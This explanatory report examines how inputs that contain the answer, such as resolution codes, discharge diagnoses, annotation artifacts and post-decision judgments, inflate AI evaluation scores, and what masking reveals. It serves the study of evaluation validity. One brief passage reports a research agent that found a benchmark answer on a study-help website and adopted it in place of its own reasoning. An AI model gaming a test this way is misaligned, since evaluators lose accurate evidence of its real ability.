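# Inputs That Contain the Answer: How They Let AI Models Skip the Reasoning, and What Masking Them Shows

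## What it means for an input to contain the answer

An answer-leaking input states or encodes the answer that an AI model is supposed to work out. Hospital records, repair logs and code repositories often contain the answer because people write or finish them after somebody has settled the question. When researchers use these records to test whether a model can diagnose, predict or classify, the model can score well by finding the answer in them. This matters because readers take the score as evidence of how the model would handle a new case, where nobody has written the answer down yet.

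The problem is older than today's language models. In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target of a prediction "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Their definition depends on whether the information is legitimately available. Whether the input contains the answer is a narrower question, and the two don't always coincide.

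### One ticket, four versions

In an invented example, an online shop stops accepting card payments at 02:00. At 02:20 the engineer on night duty opens an incident ticket, the form on which a company records a fault and its repair. By 03:10 the engineer has found the root cause. The payment service's security certificate, a file that proves to other programs that the service is genuine, expired at 02:00. Months later, someone gives the ticket to a language model and asks it to choose the root cause from four options: expired certificate, configuration change, hardware fault or software bug. How hard the question is depends on which version of the ticket the model receives.

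| Where the cause appears | Contents of the ticket |
|---|---|
| In the narrative | "Card payments failed from 02:00 because the payment service's certificate had expired. Renewed it at 03:10." |
| In a category field | "Card payments failing since 02:00." Resolution code: expired certificate. |
| In a log line | "Card payments failing since 02:00." Log, 02:00:03: "Handshake failed, certificate has expired." |
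| Nowhere | "Card payments failing since 02:00." Log, 02:00:03: "Cannot connect to payment service." All six payment servers failed in the same second, all six still respond to a basic network check, and the last software release was nine days ago. |

When the ticket doesn't state the cause, the model has to reason. If six healthy machines fail together on the hour with no recent change, the likely cause is something with a fixed end date. Real tickets can also leave out the cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on reports of cloud outages, notes that root-cause descriptions often take the form "A due to B". The incident summary usually mentions A, the visible consequence, and the models tended to repeat A and miss B. One model correctly named file upload as the affected component but attributed the failure to a generic backend problem, when the cause was a configuration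 change in a load balancer.

The label is the recorded correct answer against which researchers score a prediction, in this case "expired certificate". Decision time is when somebody would need the prediction in real use. For this ticket, that is about 02:20, when the engineer is unsure where to look. Hindsight is information that exists in a record only because somebody already knew the outcome. The resolution code and the clause after "because" in the narrative are both hindsight. The log line is not, since a machine wrote it about twenty minutes before the ticket existed. An engineer or a model would be right to use that line at 02:20, but it still leaks the answer, because reading it replaces the diagnosis.

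On a real form, it is harder to tell when each field was filled in. ServiceNow's guide to its ticketing software, *Resolve and close an incident* (2026), tells staff to enter the resolution code and resolution notes when they resolve an incident, so both are filled in after the outcome. But an administrator can also edit the description and the "Caused by Change" field after the incident has closed. A description that began at 02:20 as "card payments failing" may therefore include a sentence added the following week, and the field's name wouldn't show this.

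People also write down suspected causes before anyone has confirmed them. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that traces faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The person filing a ticket sometimes adds a theory about the cause. In one incident, a truck sometimes stopped at a forbidden ramp edge and sometimes drove onto it. The reporter blamed the speed-limit control, but the defect was in another component. A single AI agent gave three explanations, all of which followed the reporter's theory. A cause stated in a ticket leaks the answer only if it matches the label; otherwise, a model that copies it gets the answer wrong.

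A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer without the reasoning the task is meant to test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In one of their examples, rats seemed to tell the colours of a maze apart by sight but were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. In another, an image classifier relies on grass to recognise cows. A leaked answer is an extreme kind of shortcut. Testing the classifier on a picture of a cow on a beach reveals that it relies on grass, but testing a model on unusual tickets from the archive won't reveal that it copies the resolution code, because the code is right for those tickets too.

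Masking means removing, replacing or withholding the part of an input that reveals the answer. For the shop's ticket, it could mean cutting the clause after "because", blanking the resolution code, or shortening the log line to "handshake failed". A masked control is a run of the same model on the same cases after masking.

Masking is supposed to separate ability from route. Ability, which some writers call competence, is what a model can do on the task when no answer is supplied. Route is how a model reached a particular output, for instance by lookup or by inference. A model may be able to diagnose a ticket without its resolution code and still copy the code whenever there is one, so an answer that came by lookup is not evidence that the model has the ability or that it lacks it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on whether language-model benchmarks measure what they set out to measure,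 argues that for many phenomena, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is correct.

### How an answer gets into an input

An input most plainly contains the answer when the answer is written in it, as in the narrative that gives the cause. Deleting those words does not always remove the information. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) examined medical test cases that benchmark makers rewrite from discharge summaries. The largest effect they attribute to hindsight came from the case text, and masking the names of diagnoses left it unchanged. They treat the size of this effect as an upper bound because the hospital data contain no history written at the bedside for comparison. Still, a case history written by someone who knows the diagnosis can evidently differ from one written by someone who does not, even after the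 diagnosis is masked.

Other fields are recorded only after the outcome. Hospitals in the United States attach diagnostic codes to each admission, and *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* points out that staff finalise them only after discharge. A model that predicts death during a hospital stay from that stay's own codes may have "brain death" among its inputs. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) describes a less obvious case. Radiologists label scans as diseased or healthy to create training data, and they also note the size and position of each abnormality. A model that receives these notes along with the scans does very well in testing. It would not have the notes in use, because the system is meant to spare radiologists that work.

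Sometimes the label is computed from a field in the input. *Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) audits toddler autism-screening data in which the label is positive exactly when a questionnaire score is above 3. An input can also be computed from the label. Target encoding, a common way to turn categories into numbers, replaces each category with a statistic of the outcome, such as the share of past tickets from one data centre that had expired certificates. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) notes that if the statistic for a case depends on that case's own label, information about the answer enters the input. If a data centre has only one ticket, the share equals that ticket's label, 0 or 1.

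An input can also contain the answer by recording what someone did next. If the shop's ticket had contained only an order for a new certificate at 02:50, the cause would still have been clear. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, found this pattern in a published model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year. Five of its six most important inputs were drugs for high blood pressure. The model may have been identifying patients who already had the condition but had no diagnosis in their records, which a physician could infer from one prescription. Similarly, *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of starting antibiotics, which reveals sepsis. The action need not be a treatment. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) argues that a note about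 moving a patient to comfort-focused care does not predict death, because it follows from a decision staff have already made.

A simple ban on the field would not settle such cases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) discuss the same blood-pressure model in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. A new patient would not have a prescription yet, so the model could not use it. They add that if the prescription does exist when the prediction is due, predicting high blood pressure becomes trivial. The score is little evidence of foresight in either case, but the model depends on information it would not have only in the first.

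Finally, a model may fetch the answer itself. An agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as searching the web or opening files, does not receive its whole input at the start. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks what an agent may find by severity. The mildest case is a search result that points to the benchmark's own pages. A page with the text or source of the question but no answer is more serious, and a page that also has the answer is the most serious. In one medical example, an agent found the answer on a study-help website, dropped its line of reasoning and adopted that answer. For software faults, the equivalent source is the code history, which contains the repair. Seegers and colleagues list fixes, later history and developer discussions among what can leak this way, and they gave their agents each truck's code as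 it stood just before the fix.

### Contamination, duplicates and privacy

Wang and colleagues use the word "contamination" for examples in which the model receives the answer while it works, but this report treats such an answer as part of the input. Contamination usually means that the model saw the test answers during training. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset on women's employment for which all 753 test rows, with their labels, were in the collection used to train a model.

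Memorized answers and answers leaked in the input have different effects when someone alters the question. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores stayed near the minimum up to about ten copies and jumped to the maximum at around a hundred. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, performance fell back to that of models that had never seen the test. A model that copies a leaked answer from the input would still be right after either change, as long as the leaked answer matched the new question. For example, if someone rewrote the shop's ticket so that the true cause was a configuration change, and updated the resolution code to match, a model that copies the code would still be right.

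Benchmark makers often keep a private set of questions away from model developers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. This protects against contamination, but not against inputs that contain the answer. If a ticket's resolution code states the cause, a model can read the cause there even if the ticket has never been public.

Duplicate cases are a separate problem. If two engineers file tickets for the same outage, and one ticket lands in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can recall the answer from training even if neither ticket states the cause. Kapoor and Narayanan place duplicates and illegitimate input fields under different headings of their taxonomy, while *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) uses "leakage" only for images that occur in both sets. Near-duplicates can cause the same problem. Sasse and colleagues predicted psychological test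 scores from brain scans and got better results when siblings could fall on both sides of the split, since siblings' brains resemble each other. The remedy is to split the cases differently, because masking a field in the ticket would not remove the overlap between the two sets.

Privacy researchers use "leakage" in an unrelated sense. In *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), a leak occurs when personal data from a user's prompt reappear in the model's reasoning or its answer. If the model repeated a customer's name from the shop's ticket, that would be a privacy leak even if the model could not explain why payments had failed.

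### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. It means little without a majority baseline, the accuracy of a program that ignores its input and always gives the most common label. In the toddler data that Ben Ammar and Karamti audited, 728 of 1,054 children have a positive label, so a program that always answers "positive" is 69% accurate. This report gives differences in accuracy in percentage points, so going from 25% to 70% is a rise of 45 percentage points.

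Many medical studies instead report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that gives each case a risk score, AUROC is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance level is 0.5, which is also the result for a program that gives every case the same score, however common the outcome is. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, with and without a field recording mechanical ventilation. That field leaks the answer because ventilation usually begins only after admission to intensive care. Removing it lowered AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64.

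The same arithmetic can be done by hand for tickets. Suppose a test contains 100 of them, 25 for each of the four causes, and 60 have the cause in the narrative. A model copies the cause perfectly whenever it is there and otherwise gets 25% right, which is no better than the majority baseline. It answers all 60 leaking tickets correctly and 10 of the other 40:

60 × 1.00 + 40 × 0.25 = 70

The model's accuracy is 70%, but it can work out only 25% of the causes from the evidence. If the cause is masked in the 60 tickets that include it, the model should get 15 of those right on average, and 25 of all 100, provided the 60 are no easier or harder than the rest. A different model that works out 70 of the 100 causes from the evidence, and never uses the stated cause, scores 70% both before and after masking.

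## Three views of what a leaked answer does to a result

Researchers disagree about what a score is worth when some of the inputs contain the answer. On the ability view, a score should measure the ability it is named after, so anything that states the answer must be removed, even if the model's users would have it in front of them. On the availability view, only information that would not exist at decision time counts as leakage, and a good model ought to use the rest as evidence. On the reliance view, a model can have the answer in its input and still work the problem out, so a leak is grounds for suspicion but does not by itself prove that the model skipped the reasoning. A researcher can hold more than one of these views, but they lead to different conclusions about the same input.

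### The ability view

The best-known evidence for the ability view comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. Given the premise, the hypothesis is either true (labeled "entailment"), false ("contradiction") or undecided ("neutral"). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to pick the label, because whether a man is eating depends on which man the premise describes. But in 2018, Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. trained models on the hypotheses alone, and the models did far better than chance. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, report that one such model was 35 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs.

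The reason is how SNLI was built. Its premises are image captions, and the paid workers who wrote hypotheses to fit each label fell into habits. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the words that Poliak and colleagues found: "no", "sleeping" and "cat" were common in contradictions, "instrument" and "touching" in entailments. A worker who needs a false sentence about a caption full of busy people can write that they are asleep, for example. Researchers call these traces annotation artifacts. They are much weaker than a resolution code that names the cause, since "sleeping" only makes a contradiction more likely. But they let a model score well without comparing the two sentences, which is the skill the task is meant to test.

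A high score in natural language inference is poor evidence that a model can infer if another model can get much of that score without seeing the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger report that Gururangan, Poliak and others went further and suggested that datasets with artifacts may produce models that cannot learn to reason properly. The work on shortcuts by Geirhos and colleagues raises the same concern.

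On the ability view, it doesn't matter whether users would have the cue. Suppose the online shop buys a model because it diagnosed 90% of the archived tickets, nearly all of which had a log line reading "certificate has expired". The engineer on duty would have had that line too. But the shop needs help most when the log shows only a failed connection, and the 90% is weak evidence of how well the model would do then. A cue that users do have can also be wrong, like the reporter's theory in the Volvo ticket.

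Under this standard, it is hard to know where to stop removing evidence. If the log line has to go because it gives the cause away, then perhaps the fact that six healthy servers failed in the same second should go too, since a good engineer can infer the cause from that. Stronger evidence looks more like a leak, but a test without any strong evidence would measure an ability that no engineer uses. Someone has to decide which inferences count as the task, and a benchmark's name rarely makes this clear. "Root-cause analysis" could mean reading logs well or reasoning from indirect signs when the logs don't help.

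### The availability view

People who build models for a particular use have tended to separate legitimate information from leakage by when it becomes available. Kaufman and colleagues gave the standard account of leakage in a 2011 conference paper and a longer 2012 journal version. They start from the model's goal, because no one can say which information is legitimate until someone has stated what the model is to predict and for whom.

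Two of the same researchers had already set out the rule for predictions about the future, in a report on two data-mining competitions that their team won. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe a model that predicts an outcome y from a set of inputs x. The prediction falls due at a time t(x), and the outcome becomes settled only later, at t(x) + Δt. Leakage cannot occur if two conditions hold for every value in x:

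- somebody had observed it by t(x);
- nothing that happened after t(x) has changed it.

For the shop's ticket, t(x) is 02:20. The log line meets both conditions, the resolution code fails the first, and a description that someone extended a week later fails the second.

Rosset and colleagues admit that the rule is often hard to follow with databases that people keep updating, and give an example from their work at IBM. They wanted to predict which companies would buy IBM products in 2007. Adding the text of the companies' websites improved the model a good deal. But they could only get versions of the websites from after 2006, and companies that had bought a product such as WebSphere often mentioned it there. A model would use the word "WebSphere" as a sign of a future purchase, when the purchase had probably come first. They deleted the obvious product names by hand and warned that subtler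 traces might remain.

More recent work applies the same rule in a fixed order. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) predicts students' final results from their activity on a learning website. To make a prediction at day 14, the researchers first delete every click, submission and assessment record from after day 14, and only then calculate totals such as the number of active days. If they calculated the totals first, those totals would include the later weeks, and a student who had dropped out by then would stand out.

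The availability view rests on the idea that a score should forecast how the model will do in use. Including information that users won't have makes the forecast too high. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, describes the usual result as excellent performance in testing followed by silent failure in production. Withholding information that users will have makes the forecast too low. If the engineer on duty can read the log, a test without it measures performance in a situation that will never arise. Sasse and colleagues take a similarly practical view, defining leakage to include inappropriate uses of data that make an estimate too pessimistic or too optimistic, or that produce a model nobody can deploy.

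A date doesn't always settle what is legitimate, though. *KONTOGRAPH* restates the definition by Kaufman and colleagues in terms of information that would not legitimately be available "at prediction time". The original abstract uses the word "legitimately" but doesn't mention time. The difference shows up in one of the competitions that Rosset and colleagues won, where the task was to find breast cancer in mammograms. They noticed that the patients' ID numbers predicted cancer. Among the 254 patients with the lowest numbers, 36% had cancer, compared with fewer than 2% of the other 1,458.

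A patient normally has an ID number before anyone reads her scan, so a rule based only on dates would allow it. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases. For Rosset and colleagues, whether the ID leaks the answer depends on how patients were grouped. It does if patients were put in a group because they had cancer. If the groups came from places with different cancer rates, a model for use in all those places could legitimately take this into account, although a direct measure of the underlying difference would be better. The team suspected leakage, and used the ID in their winning entry.

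Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, also leave it to judgement whether a feature is legitimate. They sort leakage into eight types. Four come from a failure to keep the test set separate from the training set, for instance when both contain the same case. Three come from a test set that does not represent the cases the researchers make claims about. The remaining type, the use of illegitimate features, is the only one that concerns the input itself. A resolution code entered after the repair belongs to this type rather than to "temporal leakage", their term for when some test cases are older than the training cases.

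Kapoor and Narayanan subdivide the other types of leakage but not the one in which an input contains the answer, because judging a feature "requires domain knowledge and can be highly problem specific". Instead, they want researchers to list the features that suit the task and justify the choice. Their survey found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, and by May 2024 their running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Those totals cover all eight types of leakage, so they don't show how often an input contained the answer.

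### A doctor's order as a test of the rule

Some features, such as a hospital stay's own diagnostic codes, are plainly unavailable for a prediction during that stay under any version of the availability view. A doctor's order is harder to classify. When a doctor orders a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, the order enters the record before anyone knows the outcome, so it is available by any reasonable standard. But the doctor ordered the test because of a suspected heart attack, and a model that predicts a heart attack from the order is repeating the doctor's suspicion.

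Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how well a model can perform using this kind of information. They separate hospital record entries that reflect a clinician's decision, such as a prescription, a referral or a non-routine test order, from entries that don't, such as a routine order. Test results always fall in the second group, even if the order falls in the first. They cite an earlier finding about white blood cell counts to show how much a clinician's decision can reveal. On average, patients with abnormal counts had higher three-year survival than patients with normal counts taken at unusual times. Presumably, doctors who order a count at an unusual time, such as the middle of the night, are already worried about the patient.

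The experiment used hospital charges, the itemised records behind a patient's bill. One heart-attack patient's charges for the first day include an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests, aspirin and heparin. They do not include test results, and the database has no vital signs or clinical notes. The study covered 42.9 million hospital stays of more than one day, at 973 hospitals, between 2013 and 2018.

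The researchers built models on three sets of inputs. The smallest had only demographic data such as age, gender and type of insurance. The next added what the hospital knew on admission, such as where the patient came from and the admitting doctor's specialty. The largest also had every charge up to midnight on the first day. They compared their results with another group's best published results, which came from models that had full electronic records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results, for 216,221 patients.

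| Outcome | AUROC with charges | AUROC with full records | Pairs ranked wrongly, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 11 with charges, 5 with full records |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 29 with charges, 23 with full records |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 | 18 with charges, 14 with full records |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the gap as modest. The last column follows from the definition of AUROC if one ignores ties. It makes the gap look larger, at least for deaths, where the charges model makes more than twice as many ranking errors. But the charges model had several disadvantages. If a patient arrived at 11:30 at night, it had half an hour of charges to work with, while the comparison models had 24 hours of records. The group that built the comparison models had also used more than 200,000 hours of processor time to tune them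 and had fitted them to two particular hospitals. Nobody has run both kinds of model on the same patients, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

The researchers conclude that current models extrapolate from clinicians' thinking. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, closer to the wording of their abstract, that models with similar scores "may" work this way. They trained different models on different patients and got fairly similar scores, but two models can reach similar scores in different ways. They did not test the full-record models with the orders removed. The charges also include routine items, which the researchers could not separate from deliberate ones. Models given no charges captured most of the signal, so the 0.89 for deaths depends a good deal on facts like the patient's age.

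Another result fits their interpretation better. A model trained only on heart-attack patients did better than one trained on all patients when both were tested on heart-attack patients admitted in 2018. The same medical order can mean different things in different illnesses, so it is easier to interpret once a doctor has made the diagnosis.

Whether the orders should stay in the input seems to depend on who will read the prediction. Hospital managers who plan beds and staff don't know what each doctor suspects, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues think that models built on charges could be very useful to them. The doctor who placed the order learns nothing new and may even be misled. If the test comes back normal, the doctor may rule out the disease, while the model still reports a high risk because of the order. The same could happen at the shop. If its log shows that the engineer ran a command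 to check the certificate's expiry date, but not the result, a model could predict "expired certificate" from the command. That might help a manager decide whom to wake up, but not the engineer, who has already thought of it.

So the availability rule gives the right answer for the manager and a misleading one for the doctor or the engineer, although the input and the time are the same. Someone who holds the availability view can fix this without removing any input, by asking for a better baseline, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues do. They propose that a model should beat the scores that charges alone can reach before anyone claims it can guide doctors' decisions about individual patients. On the ability view, if the model's makers say that it reads the patient's condition, they would still have to show how well it does without the orders.

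### The reliance view

Training a model on part of the input shows what that part contains, but not what another model, trained on the whole input, does with it. This weakens the inference from charges to full records, and Srikanth and Rudinger had the problem in mind when they returned to natural language inference. They offer a thought experiment about a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. If the teacher hides the relevant context, the learner has to cheat to get the answers right. If the learner can see the context, they may learn the task properly.

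To test this, they trained two versions of RoBERTa, a language model. On SNLI, the version that saw only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, and the version that saw both the premise and the hypothesis was right 91% of the time. They did the same with a related task, in which the model reads a premise, a hypothesis and an extra sentence, and decides whether the extra sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely. The version that saw only the extra sentence was right 65% of the time, and the version that saw the full input was right 82% of the time. The full-input models were also generally more confident in the correct label. The researchers treat this only as a hint that the models use the context.

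Their main experiment, a more direct test, used cases that either the partial-input model or a simple model based on word patterns had got right, which showed that a model could answer them without proper reading. They rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed, and left the rest unchanged. In one case, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that had been getting the label from the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction", which is now wrong.

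One researcher edited 600 cases, half from each task, and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answers. On the edited SNLI cases, the full-input model was right 73% of the time on average, against 16% for the simple word-pattern model. On the other task the figures were about 75% and 24%. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but the model was right on only 42% of the neutral cases they turned into entailments. That figure is rough because it rests on 50 cases, but it suggests that the model has not simply overcome the artifacts. More likely, it usually uses the premise and sometimes relies on the hypothesis alone.

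They accept that artifacts can lead to models with exploitable habits. They describe using the full input as necessary for real inference, but don't say it is sufficient. They call strong partial-input scores "agnostic warning signs", meaning that such scores show a model might be ignoring the context but don't prove that it is.

Elazar and colleagues replied with a larger study of ten datasets, and their results are less reassuring. They replaced the premise with one taken at random from another example. Two unrelated sentences should normally be labelled "neutral", so a model that had first answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. They define a model's attentiveness as the share of these answers that change. On RTE, a small inference dataset, the models they trained scored between 97% and 100%. On the larger MNLI they scored between 47% and 82%, so even the most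 attentive model kept its answer in nearly a fifth of cases.

A strong partial-input score did not predict which datasets would produce inattentive models. In reading comprehension, models that saw only part of the input beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 percentage points, yet the models trained on the full input had attentiveness above 95%. This supports Srikanth and Rudinger's point that such baselines show only that a model can ignore context, but not their title's further claim that NLI models don't. High attentiveness is also limited evidence, because a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would do well on the swap test. Randomly paired sentences rarely share words.

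One of their results restores some support for the ability view. When they added mismatched sentence pairs to the training data of the model T5-large, its attentiveness on MNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. Its accuracy stayed at 89.3%, so no one could have told the two versions apart by accuracy alone.

All of this concerns hints, and an input that states the answer outright may have a different effect. In SNLI, the premise added 21 percentage points to RoBERTa's accuracy, so training rewarded the model for reading it. If every ticket in a training set had a correct resolution code, the rest of the ticket would add nothing to a model's accuracy, and training would not reward the model for learning to diagnose faults. A general-purpose language model may have learned to diagnose faults before it saw the shop's tickets, so the reliance view is more plausible for such a model. Balepur, Desai and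 Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, extend that view to models that write out their reasoning, some of which seemed to work out a missing question from its answer options.

### Four questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about four questions: whether the field was available, whether the model relies on it, whether it can be removed cleanly, and what removing it reveals. A field was available if it existed in its present form when the decision was due. This is the deciding question on the availability view, but on the ability view a field that gives away the answer must be removed even if it was available. A model relies on the field if its output depends on it. Finding this out requires testing the model, such as by changing the field and checking whether the answer changes, because searching the data can only show that the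 model could have used the field.

Clean removal means taking the answer out without leaving a trace or damaging the rest of the input. The other competition that Rosset and colleagues won shows how this can go wrong. The task was to identify pneumonia from hospital records, and the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes. Patients with no other condition on file were left with records of a medical event but no condition, and every such record in the test set was a pneumonia case. The team estimated that these traces alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, slightly better than the runner-up's entire model at 0.83. A model could also learn the pattern without its makers noticing.

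If a model's score drops once the answer is masked, the model may lack the ability being tested, or masking may have removed evidence it needed. The input may also now look strange to the model. Elazar and colleagues decided against simply deleting the premise because a model trained on pairs of sentences may behave oddly when given only one, whether or not it had been using both.

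## How often answers leak in published models and in systems in use

Rosset and colleagues found leaked answers in two competitions, which are too few to show how common the problem is. Measuring that requires collecting a set of studies or test cases and checking each one. The few researchers who have done this counted different things: studies that used a suspect field, cases whose text reveals the outcome, or pieces of evidence that date from after the decision. All of these counts describe research datasets. For systems in use, the best evidence concerns a single product, a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis.

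### Hospital studies that used discharge codes

Bashar Ramadan and colleagues made the most direct count of leaked answers in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. They examined studies that use MIMIC, a free database of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The database's documentation warns against using a stay's diagnostic codes, which staff finalise after discharge, to predict what happens during that stay.

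In November 2024 the team searched Google Scholar for prediction studies on the two most recent versions of MIMIC. They sorted the results by citations per year and worked down the list until they had 50 studies for each version. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted something that happened during the same hospital stay, such as death. Thirty-seven of those 92 studies (40.2%) used that stay's diagnostic codes as inputs.

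This rate is the share of studies that used the codes at all, regardless of how much the codes changed their results. Some codes stand for long-term conditions such as diabetes, which doctors often know about from earlier visits, so a model that relied mostly on those codes may have gained little from hindsight. Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun the 37 models without the codes, so nobody knows how far each score would fall.

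They did measure how much the codes can reveal, by training three common types of model to predict death in hospital from the codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or medications. The data covered 422,534 admissions, of which 2.0% ended in death. The models reached AUROCs of 0.971, 0.973 and 0.976 on admissions not used in training. Published models with many more inputs from the same database had scored lower.

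The most influential codes show why. In one of the models, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the predicted odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by about 113 and a code for palliative care by about 98. Brain death is nearly the label itself. Other codes revealed the outcome less directly. A superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important input to another model, and Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff tend to record such minor conditions when a patient is stable. If they are right, deleting the codes that obviously indicate death would still leave some hindsight in the inputs.

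Researchers also can't make the codes usable by relying on the flag that marks a condition as present on admission. Staff add that flag after they assign the codes, so it also reflects hindsight. MIMIC has no record of when staff entered or changed each code.

The 40.2% applies to frequently cited studies of one database, MIMIC. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that leakage is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, where outsiders can't check the inputs, but they say they have no findings to support this. Leakage could also be less common in those studies, because researchers who work inside a hospital can ask its staff when they fill in a field, while outside researchers who download MIMIC can't.

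### Kidney models that recognise existing disease

In a larger review, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) examined 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease published between 2021 and 2026. They counted a study as real prediction only if it had an identifiable starting point, inputs available by then, and a later kidney outcome, with the time between them stated or possible to infer. Of the 169 studies, 46 (27.2%) qualified, 122 (72.2%) detected or classified disease that patients already had, and one was unclear.

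Recognising existing disease is a legitimate task, so the 72% is not a leakage rate. The reviewers' search terms included "diagnosis" and "classification", and some of the 122 studies may never have claimed to forecast anything. The concern is that many of the models received inputs used to make the diagnosis. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, which they calculate from the level of creatinine, a waste product. Many models received creatinine or the estimate itself and then had to determine whether the patient had kidney disease. They were partly reconstructing the rule that had produced the label, much as a model could with the autism questionnaire that Ben Ammar and Karamti audited. A clinic would have the creatinine result, so using it is acceptable under the availability view, but the clinic could also apply the diagnostic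 rule without a model.

The studies also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Sixty of them used the same public dataset of 400 cases, or a direct copy, and ten more used other public benchmarks. All 70 classified existing disease. Several studies reported accuracy at or near 100%, mostly on such data. Suleiman and colleagues warn against treating repeated success on the same patients as independent confirmation.

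The reviewers used a standard checklist to judge whether each study's inputs were likely to bias its results. They had to answer "unclear" for 168 of the 169 studies, because the papers didn't describe clearly when the inputs became available and how the researchers had prepared them. So for most of this literature, readers can't tell from the paper alone whether an input leaks the answer.

### Court judgments written after the decision

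Models that predict court rulings usually get the facts of a case from the published judgment, which the judge wrote after deciding. Relatively few studies in this field predict future judgments in the strict sense, according to a 2023 paper by Medvedeva and McBride cited in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026). Most studies identify an outcome the court has already reached, using a text the court wrote to justify it.

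Watson and colleagues counted individual claims in decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which settles disputes between workers and employers. One judgment may decide several claims, such as one for unfair dismissal and one for unpaid wages. For each claim, their models received a short description and a summary of the facts. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments, using a prompt designed to exclude statements of the outcome.

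Legally trained annotators then marked claims whose text still gave the outcome away despite an attempt to exclude it. At least one of two annotators marked 289 of the 1,128 claims in the test set, or 25.6%. The rate would be lower if both had to agree, and legal experts disagree about what counts as leaking. When a law professor and a doctoral candidate separately sorted 30 three-word phrases from the data into leaking and not leaking, they agreed on 73%. A phrase such as "claimant failed to" could introduce a judge's finding against the worker or report that the worker failed to attend a meeting.

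Researchers can avoid this leak by using documents written before the judgment. Medvedeva and other colleagues tried this in 2021 with cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and their models did worse than models trained on summaries of the judgments. Watson and colleagues point out that the earlier documents lack the leaked outcome but may also lack facts that the court later considered, so the drop may have two causes. In the UK, researchers can't run the same comparison because they can rarely get the forms in which workers and employers set out their cases.

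A related task is to name the laws that apply to a case. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) reports that in two widely used benchmarks, one Indian and one European, some case descriptions contain the numbers of the statutes or articles the model is supposed to name. The researchers noticed this in a few cases they inspected at random, but did not count how many cases it affects.

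### Fact-checking with evidence from the future

In automated fact-checking, a model reads a claim along with evidence from the web and decides whether the claim is true, but the evidence can include the verdict. Glockner and colleagues showed in 2022 that evidence in datasets such as MultiFC often came from the same fact-checking article that had given the verdict (recounted in Lu and Setiawan's 2026 paper, *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*). A model could copy the verdict instead of checking the claim.

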